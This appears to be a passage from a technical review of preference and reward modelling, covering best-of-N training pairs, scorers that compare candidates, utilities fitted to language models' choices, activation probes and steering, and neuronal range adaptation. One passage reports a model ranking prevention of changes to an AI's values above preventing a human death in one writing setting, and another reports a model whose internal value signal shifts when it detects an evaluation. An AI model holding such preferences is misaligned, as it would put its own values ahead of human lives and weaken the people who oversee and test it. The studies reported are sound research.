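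The practical gain from the correlated model depends on how much tastes vary. One experiment tested whether a model given a person's ranking of four options could predict which of two others the same person would prefer. On simulated data with zero means and strong correlations, the standard model and the correlated model trained on pairs did no better than guessing, while the correlated model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79 percent of the time. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, the latter was right 57 to 68 percent of the time and beat the standard model by at most two percentage points. The proposed explanation is that some items are more popular than others, which a single score per item captures well.

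Correlations between people's preferences for different options matter more when choosing a set. For a sushi menu with two items, the standard model chose fatty tuna and tuna, which had the highest scores. The best-of-three model chose sea urchin and tuna, because people who dislike tuna often like sea urchin. Similarly, if a chatbot offers two alternative drafts, the two that an ordinary reward model scores highest may be versions of the same draft.

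### Training pairs taken from larger sets

Developers often create preference pairs by sampling $N$ responses to a prompt and having a person or a model pick the best. That response is labeled "chosen", and either the worst response or a random other one is labeled "rejected". Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what scores a reward model learns from such pairs. They assume that each response has a true quality and that the person or model always picks the best one.

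The mathematics is cleanest when the rejected response is a fresh sample from the same generator. The learned score is then the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that a response is the best of $N$ divided by its ordinary probability, plus a constant for the prompt. Suppose the generator's responses are varied enough that any particular one is rare, and let $F$ be the share of them that are worse than response $y$. For $y$ to be the best of $N$, all the other $N-1$ samples must be worse, which has probability $F^{N-1}$. The score is therefore

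$$r(x,y) = (N-1)\log F(x,y) + c(x).$$

If the rejected response is the worst of a separate set of $N$, the same reasoning gives a score of $(N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F} + c(x)$. Both formulas increase with $F$, so the scores rank responses correctly, as Pukdee and colleagues prove. But the size of the gap between two responses' scores depends on choices unrelated to those responses, such as $N$. The table gives the gap between a response at the generator's 90th percentile and one at its median.

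| $N$ | Best against a fresh sample | Best against the worst of another set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 15.4 |

Changing the generator has a similar effect. Suppose two responses are at the 90th and 95th percentiles of a weak generator's outputs but at the 30th and 60th percentiles of a strong one's. With $N = 4$ and fresh rejected samples, the gap between their scores is 0.16 with the weak generator and 2.08 with the strong one. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a generator that often produces responses whose quality falls between those of the responses the reward model will later have to tell apart.

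The formula causes a worse problem for comparisons across prompts, because percentiles run from 0 to 1 on every prompt, whether the generator's answers are mostly excellent or mostly wrong. Apart from the free constant $c(x)$, scores therefore have the same distribution on every prompt, much as in reward collapse. The gap in score between the median answer and the best answer is the same for a question the generator handles well as for one it can't handle. In a real network, shared features may make the scores reflect some of the difference in answer quality between prompts, but fitting the data doesn't require this.

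In practice, the rejected response comes from the same set as the chosen one, so it is always worse. With a perfect judge, the same response wins every time a given pair is compared, so widening the gap between their scores always improves the fit. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the scores have an upper limit, they approach the scores from the cleaner case as $N$ grows.

Larger sets also change which comparisons the data contain. Two responses drawn at random are both below the median 25 percent of the time. With $N = 8$, this happens in only 0.4 percent of pairs, because all eight samples must be below the median. The training data therefore include clear examples of excellent responses beating others but almost no comparisons between poor ones. Pukdee and colleagues suggest a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when generating responses is the main cost. Their experiments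 on synthetic and real preference data support the predicted trade-off.

The Bradley–Terry loss treats each of these pairs as a choice between two responses, even though the winner had to beat $N-1$ others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes this kind of error in robots that learn what people want from their behaviour. Such a robot treats a person's choice as roughly the best in some set, such as the movements the person could have demonstrated. If the robot is wrong about the set, it may draw the wrong conclusion from the choice. For example, suppose someone accepts a mediocre draft because the other two on the screen were worse. A learner that assumes every possible draft was available would wrongly infer that the person prefers mediocre drafts.

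Freedman and colleagues classify the ways a robot can be wrong about the set of options a person chose from. They find that the effects vary, and that some kinds of mistake neither help nor harm on average. The mistake in best-of-$N$ data does not harm the ranking of responses to the same prompt, at least with a perfect judge. But it does affect a fixed score threshold, because changing $N$ between two versions of a reward model changes what a score gap of 1 means.

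### Scorers that read all the candidates

For some tasks, a scorer needs the other options as input. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, use the example of picking the median of three numbers. From 2, 5 and 8, the right choice is 5. If 1 replaces the 8, the right choice is 2. A pointwise scorer gives each number the same score in both sets, so it ranks 2 and 5 in the same order both times and gets at least one choice wrong. Converting the scores into probabilities that sum to 1 doesn't help, because the order of 2 and 5 stays the same.

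Other candidates can also be useful evidence. If three of four sampled solutions to a math problem reach 12 and the fourth reaches 15, a judge that can't check the algebra has some reason to mark down the fourth. Reading two responses side by side can also reveal differences that separate ratings miss, as it did in the audit of an LLM judge described in an earlier section.

Li, Shi and colleagues compared three designs built on the same 2-billion-parameter language model. The joint scorer reads all the candidates in one prompt and scores each one by the model's preference for its letter as the answer. The pointwise scorer reads one candidate at a time. The third design, Candidate Attention, reads the candidates separately, then lets their internal representations interact in a small final network. They trained all three on about 115,000 examples of ordinary decisions and tested them on choices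 that a software agent might face.

| Task | Joint | Pointwise | Candidate Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a function to call | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Choosing among similar tools | 77% | 74% | 74% |
| Judging whether any function fits | 76% | 55% | 59% |
| Choosing an action (Open-Jev) | 40% | 63% | 62% |
| Choosing a web page element from up to 16 | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Choosing a web page element from up to 64 | 9% | 15% | 15% |

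The largest differences between the pointwise and joint scorers have little to do with comparing candidates. Part of the Open-Jev set comes from a platform game in which the same action is correct on nearly all of 105 steps. The pointwise scorer chose that action 90 percent of the time, while the joint scorer never chose it, apparently because it favored certain answer letters regardless of where the action was listed. On the question of whether any function fits, yes was correct in 17 percent of cases. The pointwise scorer chose yes in 52 percent of cases and the joint scorer in 26 percent. When the options were 64 web page elements, the joint scorer had to use 40 answer labels that were absent from its training data.

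To isolate the effect of comparison, Li, Shi and colleagues built two tasks that no pointwise scorer can solve. One asks for the tool with the median fee, and the other asks for the only tool whose function isn't repeated in different words by another tool. Each question comes in two versions that differ in one candidate. Replacing that candidate changes which of two other candidates is correct, and a scorer succeeds only if it gets both versions right. The table gives the success rate on inputs like those in training and on inputs with new fees, functions and wording.

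| Share of such tasks in training | Joint, familiar inputs | Joint, new inputs | Candidate Attention, familiar | Candidate Attention, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 percent | 99% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 percent | 99% | 81% | 9% | 0% |

The pointwise scorer inevitably scored 0 percent throughout, because it scores each candidate separately. The joint scorer could read every candidate, but it also failed almost completely until its training included tasks that depend on the option set. Replacing 10 percent of the training examples with such tasks was enough to teach it, and lowered its accuracy on the ordinary decisions by less than one percentage point. Candidate Attention hardly learned the tasks even when they made up half of its training. In one run with a lower learning rate, it reached 79 percent on familiar inputs but only 3 percent on new ones.

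These results come from one small model and two artificial tasks, and the researchers had looked at the test sets during earlier rounds of work. They are still a useful warning that an LLM judge may not compare the candidates even when its prompt includes all of them, and that its scores may change for the wrong reasons.

### Adding an option that should make no difference

The opposite failure is a score that changes when it shouldn't. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve language models on investment choices. A typical prompt offers option A, with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and option B, with 12 percent and 20 percent. The model must answer with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster then add an option C with a lower return and a higher risk than both A and B, such as a return of 4 percent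 and a standard deviation of 25 percent.

C changes neither the right answer nor what the model knows about A and B, since the prompt already states their returns and risks. The odds of A against B should therefore stay the same. Buchanan and Foster measure how nearly they do with an index,

$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}},$$

where $D$ is the change in the log-odds of A against B. The index is 1 if the odds don't change and approaches 0 as the change grows. They presented the options in different orders and corrected for the models' tendency to favour certain positions.

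Average scores on the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o at 0.30 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.50. For a single comparison, a score of 0.12 means that adding C multiplied or divided the odds of choosing A over B by about 15. The models were much more consistent in other ways. All twelve always preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings of three investments rarely formed a cycle. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't, so a useless third option will change the choice only when the first two are close.

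The index is a poor way to compare models because it depends on how strongly each model's log-odds respond to the same difference between investments, which varies widely. One extra percentage point of expected return adds about 1.48 to the log-odds for Gemma 4 but only 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B. A model with large log-odds will show a large change $D$ even if the disturbance is small compared with its usual preferences. Among the seven models whose internal scores the researchers could read directly, the order by index is almost exactly the reverse of the order by responsiveness.

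Dividing the change in log-odds by the model's responsiveness converts the effect of C into an equivalent change in expected return. These figures are rough because the calculation treats each model's average index as if it came from a single comparison.

| Model | Index | Change in log-odds | Equivalent change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.12 | 2.7 | 1.8 points |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.32 | 1.7 | 2.6 points |
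| Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 | 1.6 | 6.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.5 | 3.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.2 | 4.1 points |

By this measure, Gemma 4 is the least affected of the five, although it has the lowest index. Llama 3.1 8B looks consistent mainly because it expresses all its preferences weakly. Even 1.8 points is a large effect for an option that nobody should choose, given that expected returns in the experiment range from 2 to 18 percent.

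## Preference scores measured inside language models

Buchanan and Foster measured how a useless option changes a language model's choices. Other researchers use a model's choices to compute a score for each option, then look for that score in the model's internal states. They may ask the model to choose between any two options in a large collection, such as receiving a kayak and a 10 percent fall in global poverty. This avoids a weakness of reward models, whose preference data rarely connect responses to different prompts. All the options in one experiment therefore share a zero, but that zero does not carry over to another experiment or to the same experiment repeated in another setting.

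### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each outcome. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they tested only a subset. They started with a random selection, fitted initial utilities, and then mostly added pairs of outcomes that had similar utilities and few comparisons so far.

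A fitted utility is a number assigned to an outcome so that the numbers together best predict the model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstone model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean $\mu$ with a noise level $\sigma$:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the two means, $s$ is their combined noise, and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the ratio into a probability. Each outcome has its own noise level, so the same gap can predict different probabilities. With a gap of 1, the model should pick the better outcome 92 percent of the time if both noise levels are 0.5, but only 64 percent of the time if both are 2.

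Multiplying every mean and every noise level by 3, then adding 10 to every mean, leaves every predicted choice the same, because the 10 cancels in $d$ and the 3 cancels between $d$ and $s$. The zero and the unit are therefore conventions of each fit, and a utility of 0.4 for the kayak means nothing by itself. The choices do determine the order of the outcomes and the ratio of one gap to another, for example whether the step from a kayak to a horse is half the step from a horse to an apartment in New York.

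These comparisons still provide more information than a typical reward model's training data. Each outcome is compared with many others instead of just one, so the fit can separate noise from utility. This separation assumes that the noise in two utilities is independent, and the proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues implies that pairwise choices alone can't confirm that assumption.

A model's utilities are meaningful only if it chooses consistently. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices formed fewer cycles, under 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest, and that fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

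The best-known results in the paper are exchange rates. For each kind of good $X$, such as lives saved in one country, the researchers fit a curve to the utility of $N$ units:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They then find the quantities of two goods that have equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The choice of zero and unit doesn't affect this rate, because changing either one changes both curves in the same way. But the logarithm makes the rate very sensitive to the slope $a$. If two goods have the same slope, a tenfold exchange rate corresponds to a utility gap of only $2.3a$. A model that hardly distinguishes 10 deaths from 100 has a small $a$, so even a slight preference between countries produces a large exchange rate. A large rate could therefore reflect indifference to the number of deaths as much as a strong preference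 between the countries.

### The same outcomes in five settings

Comparing utilities from two fits requires options that appear in both and a rule for aligning the two scales. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their measurements in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels and in the middle of long software logs, and found that the resulting utilities were highly correlated. Correlation suits this comparison because it ignores the arbitrary zero and unit of each scale. For the same reason, it can't be used to tell whether all the outcomes became more attractive or whether the gaps between them grew.

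Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the job a model was doing when it chose between outcomes. They told each of five language models that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and included a neutral version with no such job. Each model compared every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times in each setting, and could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. The outcomes covered six domains (human life, money, animals, AI agency, world events and the model's own preservation).

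Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every setting. They warn against standardising each setting on its own average, because that average shifts when any outcome's utility changes. An example with invented utilities for three outcomes shows the problem.

| Outcome | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 1, minus its mean | Setting 2, minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
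| Receive $100 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Save a life | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Saving a life has gained 3 points in value, and the other two outcomes have not changed. Subtracting the means makes it look as if saving a life gained only 2 points and the others lost 1 each. Reference centering has a similar effect on reward scores.

An anchor works only if its value is the same in every setting. If writing a Reddit post makes the anchor, "no change", less appealing by 1 point and affects nothing else, all the other outcomes will seem to rise by 1 point. The choices can't be used to tell which description is right, because both predict the same choices. Anchoring one outcome also doesn't fix the unit of the scale when the noise levels are not fixed, so comparing the sizes of gaps between settings requires a second convention.

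Rankings don't depend on either convention. Over all 50 outcomes, the rank correlation between settings averaged 0.96. The outcomes range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so the correlation can be high even if a model reorders the outcomes between those extremes. In significance tests on individual outcomes, 22 percent of comparisons between two settings showed a change of rank, and 61 percent of outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of settings.

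Within domains, agreement was often weaker. The average rank correlation was 0.96 for world events and 0.88 for human life. For Qwen3-30B, the human life correlation fell to 0.42 between the two settings that differed most. Mistral Small 4's lowest correlation for self-preservation was 0.40, though that domain contains only a few outcomes. In one of the more troubling shifts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

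Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates change between settings by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. They define the exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, $|\mu_A/\mu_B|$, and calculate the factor by dividing the largest of the five settings' ratios by the smallest. The ratio doesn't depend on the unit of utility, but it does depend on where zero is set, and it becomes unstable when $B$ is worth about as much as no change. Sampling noise also pushes the largest of five estimates above the smallest, so the factor would exceed 1 even if the setting had no effect.

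They conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double, because the ratio of a life's utility to that of \$1 million or \$100 million varies by a factor of about 1.89. This doesn't follow, because a ratio of utilities gives a price only if utility is proportional to money, and the logarithmic curves in *Utility Engineering* suggest that it isn't. Suppose each hundredfold increase in money adds 1 point of utility, with \$1 at zero, so \$1 million has a utility of 3. A life with a utility of 3 is then worth \$1 million, but if its utility rises by a factor of 1.89 to 5.67, it is worth about \$220 billion.

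The evidence from ranks is more reliable, and it is enough to show that a model's fitted utility is specific to a particular setting. Trhlik and colleagues leave open why the setting matters. The model's preferences may change when it writes for Reddit, or it may be predicting what a Reddit post should favour.

### Finding utilities in internal states

As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, the activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

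$$\hat\mu = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and token, and researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat\mu$ comes close to a known quantity, such as a fitted utility. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, compute a reward score as a similar weighted sum, but train it with the Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't change when all the scores for one prompt shift by the same amount. Training a probe to predict fitted utilities does penalize errors in the differences between topics, because all the targets are measured from the same zero point.

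Mazeika and colleagues trained such probes on outcomes shown one at a time and found that, in larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete. The tasks came from a set of 6,000 that included ordinary chat requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task, then trained a probe to predict it from the model's activations at the end of a prompt showing that task alone.

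| Result | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| The same, for topics absent from training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Gap between true and false statements, in standard deviations | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Change in choice probability from steering | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The second row is some of the best evidence for a shared zero. Gilg and colleagues held out each of 14 topics in turn, trained the probe on the others, and pooled the predictions for all the held-out topics before calculating the correlation. If the probe had scored an entire held-out topic too high or too low, the correlation would have been lower, although small errors of this kind are possible even with a correlation of 0.83.

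A probe might predict utilities from a task's topic without detecting how the model values the task. A second probe, trained on embeddings from a separate text encoder, was used to check this. It predicted the utilities less well than probes trained on either language model's activations, and the gap was wider on unfamiliar topics. The encoder is an imperfect control because it is smaller than the language models and may represent the tasks in less detail.

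A better control is to change the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. Gilg and colleagues did this with personas, characters that a prompt instructs the model to adopt. In one experiment, Gemma read completed responses to harmful requests and to harmless versions of those requests. With no persona, the probe's output was 4.52 points lower for the harmful responses than for the harmless ones. With a sadistic persona, it was 1.15 points higher for the harmful responses. The encoder probe scored the harmful responses lower both with and without the persona. On Qwen, and on Gemma when the probe was applied to the request alone, the gap shrank under the sadistic persona but did not reverse.

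The researchers also tested a probe trained without any persona on six personas. The sadistic persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, yet when the probe was applied to activations under that persona, its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the persona's utilities. The correlation should have been negative if the probe had only predicted the assistant's choices, though 0.24 corresponds to only 6 percent of the variance. For a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be sadistic, transfer was close to zero in both directions (−0.10 and 0.05), so changing the weights may separate preferences more thoroughly than changing the prompt does.

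These transfer figures don't show that scores have the same level across personas, because adding 10 to every output under the sadistic persona would leave the correlation at 0.24. Gilg and colleagues standardise each persona's utilities when comparing topics between personas, because each fit has its own zero and unit. The result can show that the sadistic persona ranks harmful tasks far above its own average, but not that it values them more than the assistant values mathematics. The reversal on harmful responses avoids this problem because it compares two scores under the same persona, where a shared offset cancels.

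### Steering with the probe's direction

A probe can predict a choice from activations that do not help cause it. Researchers test for a causal role by steering, which means changing the activations along the probe's direction while the model runs. Gilg and colleagues presented two tasks, added a multiple of the direction to the activations over one task's text, and subtracted it over the other's. In Gemma, the probability of choosing the task that received the addition rose from about 1 percent at the most negative multiple to 99 percent at the most positive. Steering by the same amount along random directions had no effect.

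The same steering method had almost no effect on Qwen across a fortyfold range of strengths, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities more accurately than Gemma's. That test used only ten pairs of tasks. Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left its choice unchanged on 98 to 99 percent of pairs. Steering therefore shows that this direction can control Gemma's choices, but it doesn't show that Gemma normally chooses by using a single stored value.

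The steering experiments also provide little evidence about whether a score is absolute. In the main experiment, the researchers raised one task's score and lowered the other's, which would work equally well whether the model compared absolute values or stored only the difference. When both tasks were harmless, boosting only one had a small effect, while suppressing only one could completely control the choice. The researchers suggest this is because most harmless tasks are already near the top of the scale.

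### An axis for expected success

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked in Qwen3-8B for a different quantity, the model's expectation that its current approach will succeed. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. For the next paragraph after the player discovered the rule, they subtracted the average activations before the rule-satisfying token from the average after it. The value axis is the mean of these differences across all the conversations, and computing it requires no preference pairs or fitted utilities.

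The measure of a text's value is the cosine between its activations and this axis, averaged over tokens. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Nothing in the construction makes 0 correspond to an even chance of success, even though it looks like a natural zero.

The axis distinguished tokens before success from tokens after it under 25 rules that the researchers had not used to build it, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.95. On competition mathematics, the value dropped when the model began to backtrack. It also separated questions where the model usually called its answer correct from the rest, with an area above 0.75. This separation compares levels across prompts, but all the prompts are mathematics problems, and the values are checked against the model's stated confidence. Steering towards high value made Qwen backtrack less and write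 code with fewer comments, while steering towards low value did the opposite.

Jiang and colleagues also compared levels across unrelated prompts. They measured the value of 55,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena just before the model began to answer. The highest values went to requests to extract a figure from a passage in a fixed format, and the lowest to politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China. They interpreted the difference as one of confidence. But a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* was also among the lowest, and a model seems unlikely to fail at that. The pattern could equally come from an offset for certain topics or formats. Comparing the values with success rates on very different kinds of prompts would help decide between these explanations.

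Another of their experiments shows how such an offset can arise. They gave coding questions to a model that other researchers had trained to associate a fictional company, Wood Labs, with evaluations. The system prompt mentioned either Wood Labs or ordinary deployment. The value was about 0.7 standard deviations higher with the Wood Labs prompt, whereas there was almost no difference before that training. The model may have expected to do better in evaluations, where the criteria are clearer. Either way, a fixed threshold on the value axis would treat similar questions differently because of a company name.

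### A claim about relative coding that failed

The probes in the studies above apply to one item at a time. A model might instead represent preference only as a relation between two items. The first version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reported strong evidence for this. Kirin used pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences and tested probes on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe on the difference between two replies' activations picked the preferred reply 84.5 percent of the time. A probe on single replies correctly identified them as chosen or rejected only 21.75 percent of the time, far below chance.

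Both figures came from leakage between training and test data, as Kirin explains in a revised version that withdraws the claim. The first probe's data contained each difference twice, once with its sign reversed. Splitting the rows at random put many differences in the training set and their reversed copies in the test set. If a linear probe has no constant term and classifies one correctly, it also classifies the other correctly. For the second probe, 74 percent of test replies had their partner in the training set. The two replies came from the same conversation but had opposite labels, so a probe that had memorised features of the conversation gave the test reply its partner's label, which was wrong.

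After Kirin kept both members of each pair on the same side of the split, the difference probe was right 61.5 percent of the time. The single-reply probe, when ranking the same pairs, was right 60.8 percent of the time, and the gap between them was within sampling error. In fact, no comparison between linear probes could have supported the original claim, because

$$w \cdot (h_1 - h_2) = w \cdot h_1 - w \cdot h_2.$$

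A linear score of the difference between two replies always equals the difference between their separate scores. This need not hold for nonlinear networks, so Kirin trained one that takes both replies together and another that scores each alone. The first reached 65.6 percent and the second 64.9 percent. The interval for the gap runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, so under a rule fixed in advance, it remains unresolved whether taking the replies together improves the result.

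The corrected figures are also weak evidence of prompt offsets. The single-reply probe ranks 60.8 percent of pairs correctly, but it labels only 54.9 percent of individual replies correctly, a task that requires one cut-off for all conversations. Accuracy should be higher on pairs because each provides two scores, but if the scores were independent and normally distributed, 54.9 percent on single replies would imply only about 57 percent on pairs. The extra accuracy suggests that much of each score comes from the conversation and cancels within the pair.

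### Holding one option fixed

A more direct test of whether the probe's output tracks absolute or relative value would keep one option the same and change the others. Suppose a task has a fitted utility of 5. Researchers could show it first with tasks of utility 0 and 4, then with tasks of utility 6 and 10, and record the probe's output for it each time. The output would stay the same if it tracks absolute value, but fall from 2 to −2 if it tracks value relative to the set's average. It might instead depend on where the task falls between the worst and best options in the set, as the responses of some neurons do.

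With only one companion, the outcome can be a single number. Let $v_X$ be the utility of the fixed task and $v_Y$ that of its companion, and fit

$$\text{output} = \alpha v_X - \beta v_Y + \text{constant}$$

over many pairs. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ is 0 for purely absolute coding and 1 if the output depends only on the difference. Values in between would indicate a mixture. Estimating $\alpha$ also checks that the probe still works when two tasks appear together, which matters because Gilg and colleagues trained theirs on tasks shown alone.

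The companion task has to come before the fixed task, because models such as Gemma process text from left to right and the activations over a task can't depend on anything that comes later. If the fixed task came first, its score would be the same whatever followed, and the test would wrongly indicate absolute coding. The fixed task also has to stay in the same position throughout. Companions should include tasks of similar utility but different topic and length, because any change in the preceding text can shift the activations.

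Moving the probe to the end of the prompt would create another problem, because Gilg and colleagues found that activations there carry the model's choice. When they replaced these activations with ones from a prompt that listed the two tasks in the opposite order, the choice flipped in 57 percent of cases. A good companion task makes the model less likely to choose the fixed task, so a probe that partly detects the choice would give a lower output even if the underlying values were absolute. Analysing only trials in which the model made the same choice would reduce this problem.

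None of these five studies reports such a test. Trhlik and colleagues measured choices, not activations. Mazeika and colleagues applied their probes to options shown alone, as did Gilg and colleagues. Gilg and colleagues also refit their utilities after removing each of the five task sources in turn, and the new utilities had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 with the old ones, so the pattern doesn't depend heavily on which tasks are in the collection. But the probe's input never included a second option, and a correlation can't reveal whether all the utilities rose or fell by the same amount.

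An experiment with the value axis came closer to testing whether a word's value depends on the list it appears in. Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer one word, gave them lists containing it, and measured the value of each word in the list when the model gave it as the answer. The preferred word had the highest value in 36 percent of trials, up from 21 percent before training. But they compared words within the same list, so a test of the same word across different lists is still missing. If any word appeared in several lists, its raw values might already give a first answer, but its rank within each list can't.

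## How neurons code value relative to the available rewards

Neuroscientists have long run the kind of experiment that is missing for language models, in which one option stays the same while the others change. They insert fine electrodes into an animal's brain and count single neurons' spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, while the animal expects or chooses a reward. Many of these recordings come from the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. In some recordings, a neuron's response to a reward seems to depend on the alternatives, and in others it doesn't seem to. These results can be compatible because "the alternatives" can mean either what the animal can choose now or what it has been getting for the past few minutes.

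### The same piece of apple

Wolfram Schultz's *OFC reward preference* illustrates a result that his laboratory published in 1999. Two macaque monkeys nearly always chose a raisin over a piece of apple, and apple over cereal. During the recordings, they did not choose. A picture showed which food was coming, and each block of trials included only two of the three foods. One neuron fired strongly before the apple arrived when the other food in the block was cereal, but hardly at all when the other food was raisins.

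Sixty-five neurons responded differently to different foods, and the responses of 40 of them depended on which two foods were in the block. Twenty-seven of those 40 fired more for the better food, and the other 13 fired more for the worse one. In *Relative reward processing in primate striatum*, Cromwell, Hassani and Schultz found similar shifts in nearly half of the neurons they studied in the macaque striatum, a deeper structure involved in movement and reward.

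These neurons might encode only a food's rank, or they might encode its value on a scale from the worst food in the block to the best. With two foods in a block, both would produce the same responses, so telling them apart takes at least three values. If the rewards in a block were worth 1, 2 and 10, a neuron that encodes rank would respond to the middle one halfway up its range, while a neuron that encodes value on this scale would respond only a ninth of the way up.

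### Unchanged by the other juice

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues had monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts, such as one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice. From many such choices, the researchers calculated how many drops of one juice were worth one drop of the other, which put every offer on a common scale. The review *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three types of neurons in the central orbitofrontal cortex. Offer value cells respond to the value of one particular juice, chosen value cells respond to the value of whichever juice the monkey picks, and the third type responds to which juice it picks.

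Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, found that a neuron's response to one juice usually didn't depend on which other juices were available at the same time, a property neuroscientists call menu invariance. They concluded that these neurons encode economic value and not relative preference, the opposite of what the apple experiment seemed to show.

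Menu invariance matters because choices based on menu-invariant values are always transitive (free of cycles), apart from errors caused by noise. If a monkey prefers juice A to B, B to C, and C to A, the value of at least one juice must change with the alternative. But an animal can have transitive preferences without menu-invariant neurons, because a code that divides every value by the same total also keeps the options in order. The parietal neurons described below appear to use such a code.

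### Why a neuron gains by rescaling

Every neuron has a maximum firing rate, and its spike count varies from trial to trial even when the reward is the same. A neuron that had to represent every reward from a drop of juice to a year's supply of food would respond almost identically to one drop and two drops.

In a simplified example, neurons that cover a wider range of values lead to less accurate choices. Two neurons each code the value of one option, and each can fire at most 40 spikes before the animal decides. Their spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The options are worth 5 and 6, and the animal takes the one whose neuron fires more spikes, guessing if they tie. If the neurons cover values from 0 to 100, they average 2.0 and 2.4 spikes, and the animal chooses correctly about 58 percent of the time. If they cover only 0 to 10, they average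 20 and 24 spikes, and it chooses correctly about 73 percent of the time. Making the response ten times steeper increases the difference between the average counts tenfold but the noise only about threefold. Pooling many neurons also reduces errors, but only up to a point, because neurons share some of their random variation.

A neuron therefore gains by spreading its full firing range over the values that actually occur. This is the efficient-coding argument for range adaptation, which in its complete form is

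$$\text{coded value} = \frac{V - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}.$$

A reward worth 10 has a coded value of 1.0 in a context with values from 0 to 10, and 0.5 in a context with values from 0 to 20. Equal steps in value remain equal steps in the code within one context, but the code is ambiguous between contexts, since 0.5 stands for 5 in the first and 10 in the second. Both the zero and the unit of the code depend on the context.

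Recordings from the juice task fit this formula fairly well. Padoa-Schioppa (2010) summarised data he had published a year earlier, covering 937 responses to the value of one offered juice and 817 to the value of the chosen juice. The range of values varied from 2 to 10 units across sessions, but the spread of firing rates did not differ significantly with it, which implies that each unit of value changed firing less when the range was wide. However, the comparison was between different neurons in different sessions, and finding no significant difference doesn't establish that adaptation was complete.

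*BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* provides evidence of range adaptation in people too. Participants chose between a fixed immediate payment and various delayed ones while a scanner measured blood-oxygen signals in their brains. The subjective values of the delayed payments covered a narrow range in one condition and a wide range in the other. Signals across a network of areas that track value, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, were consistent with range adaptation.

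### The present menu and the recent past

Range adaptation and menu invariance both hold if a neuron's scale depends on many recent trials rather than on the other option in the current trial. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that some adaptation occurs from one trial to the next, but full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. The table shows how a fully adapted neuron that codes the value of apple juice would respond.

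| Apple juice values in recent trials | Value of the other juice now | Value of the apple juice now | Response, as a share of the maximum |
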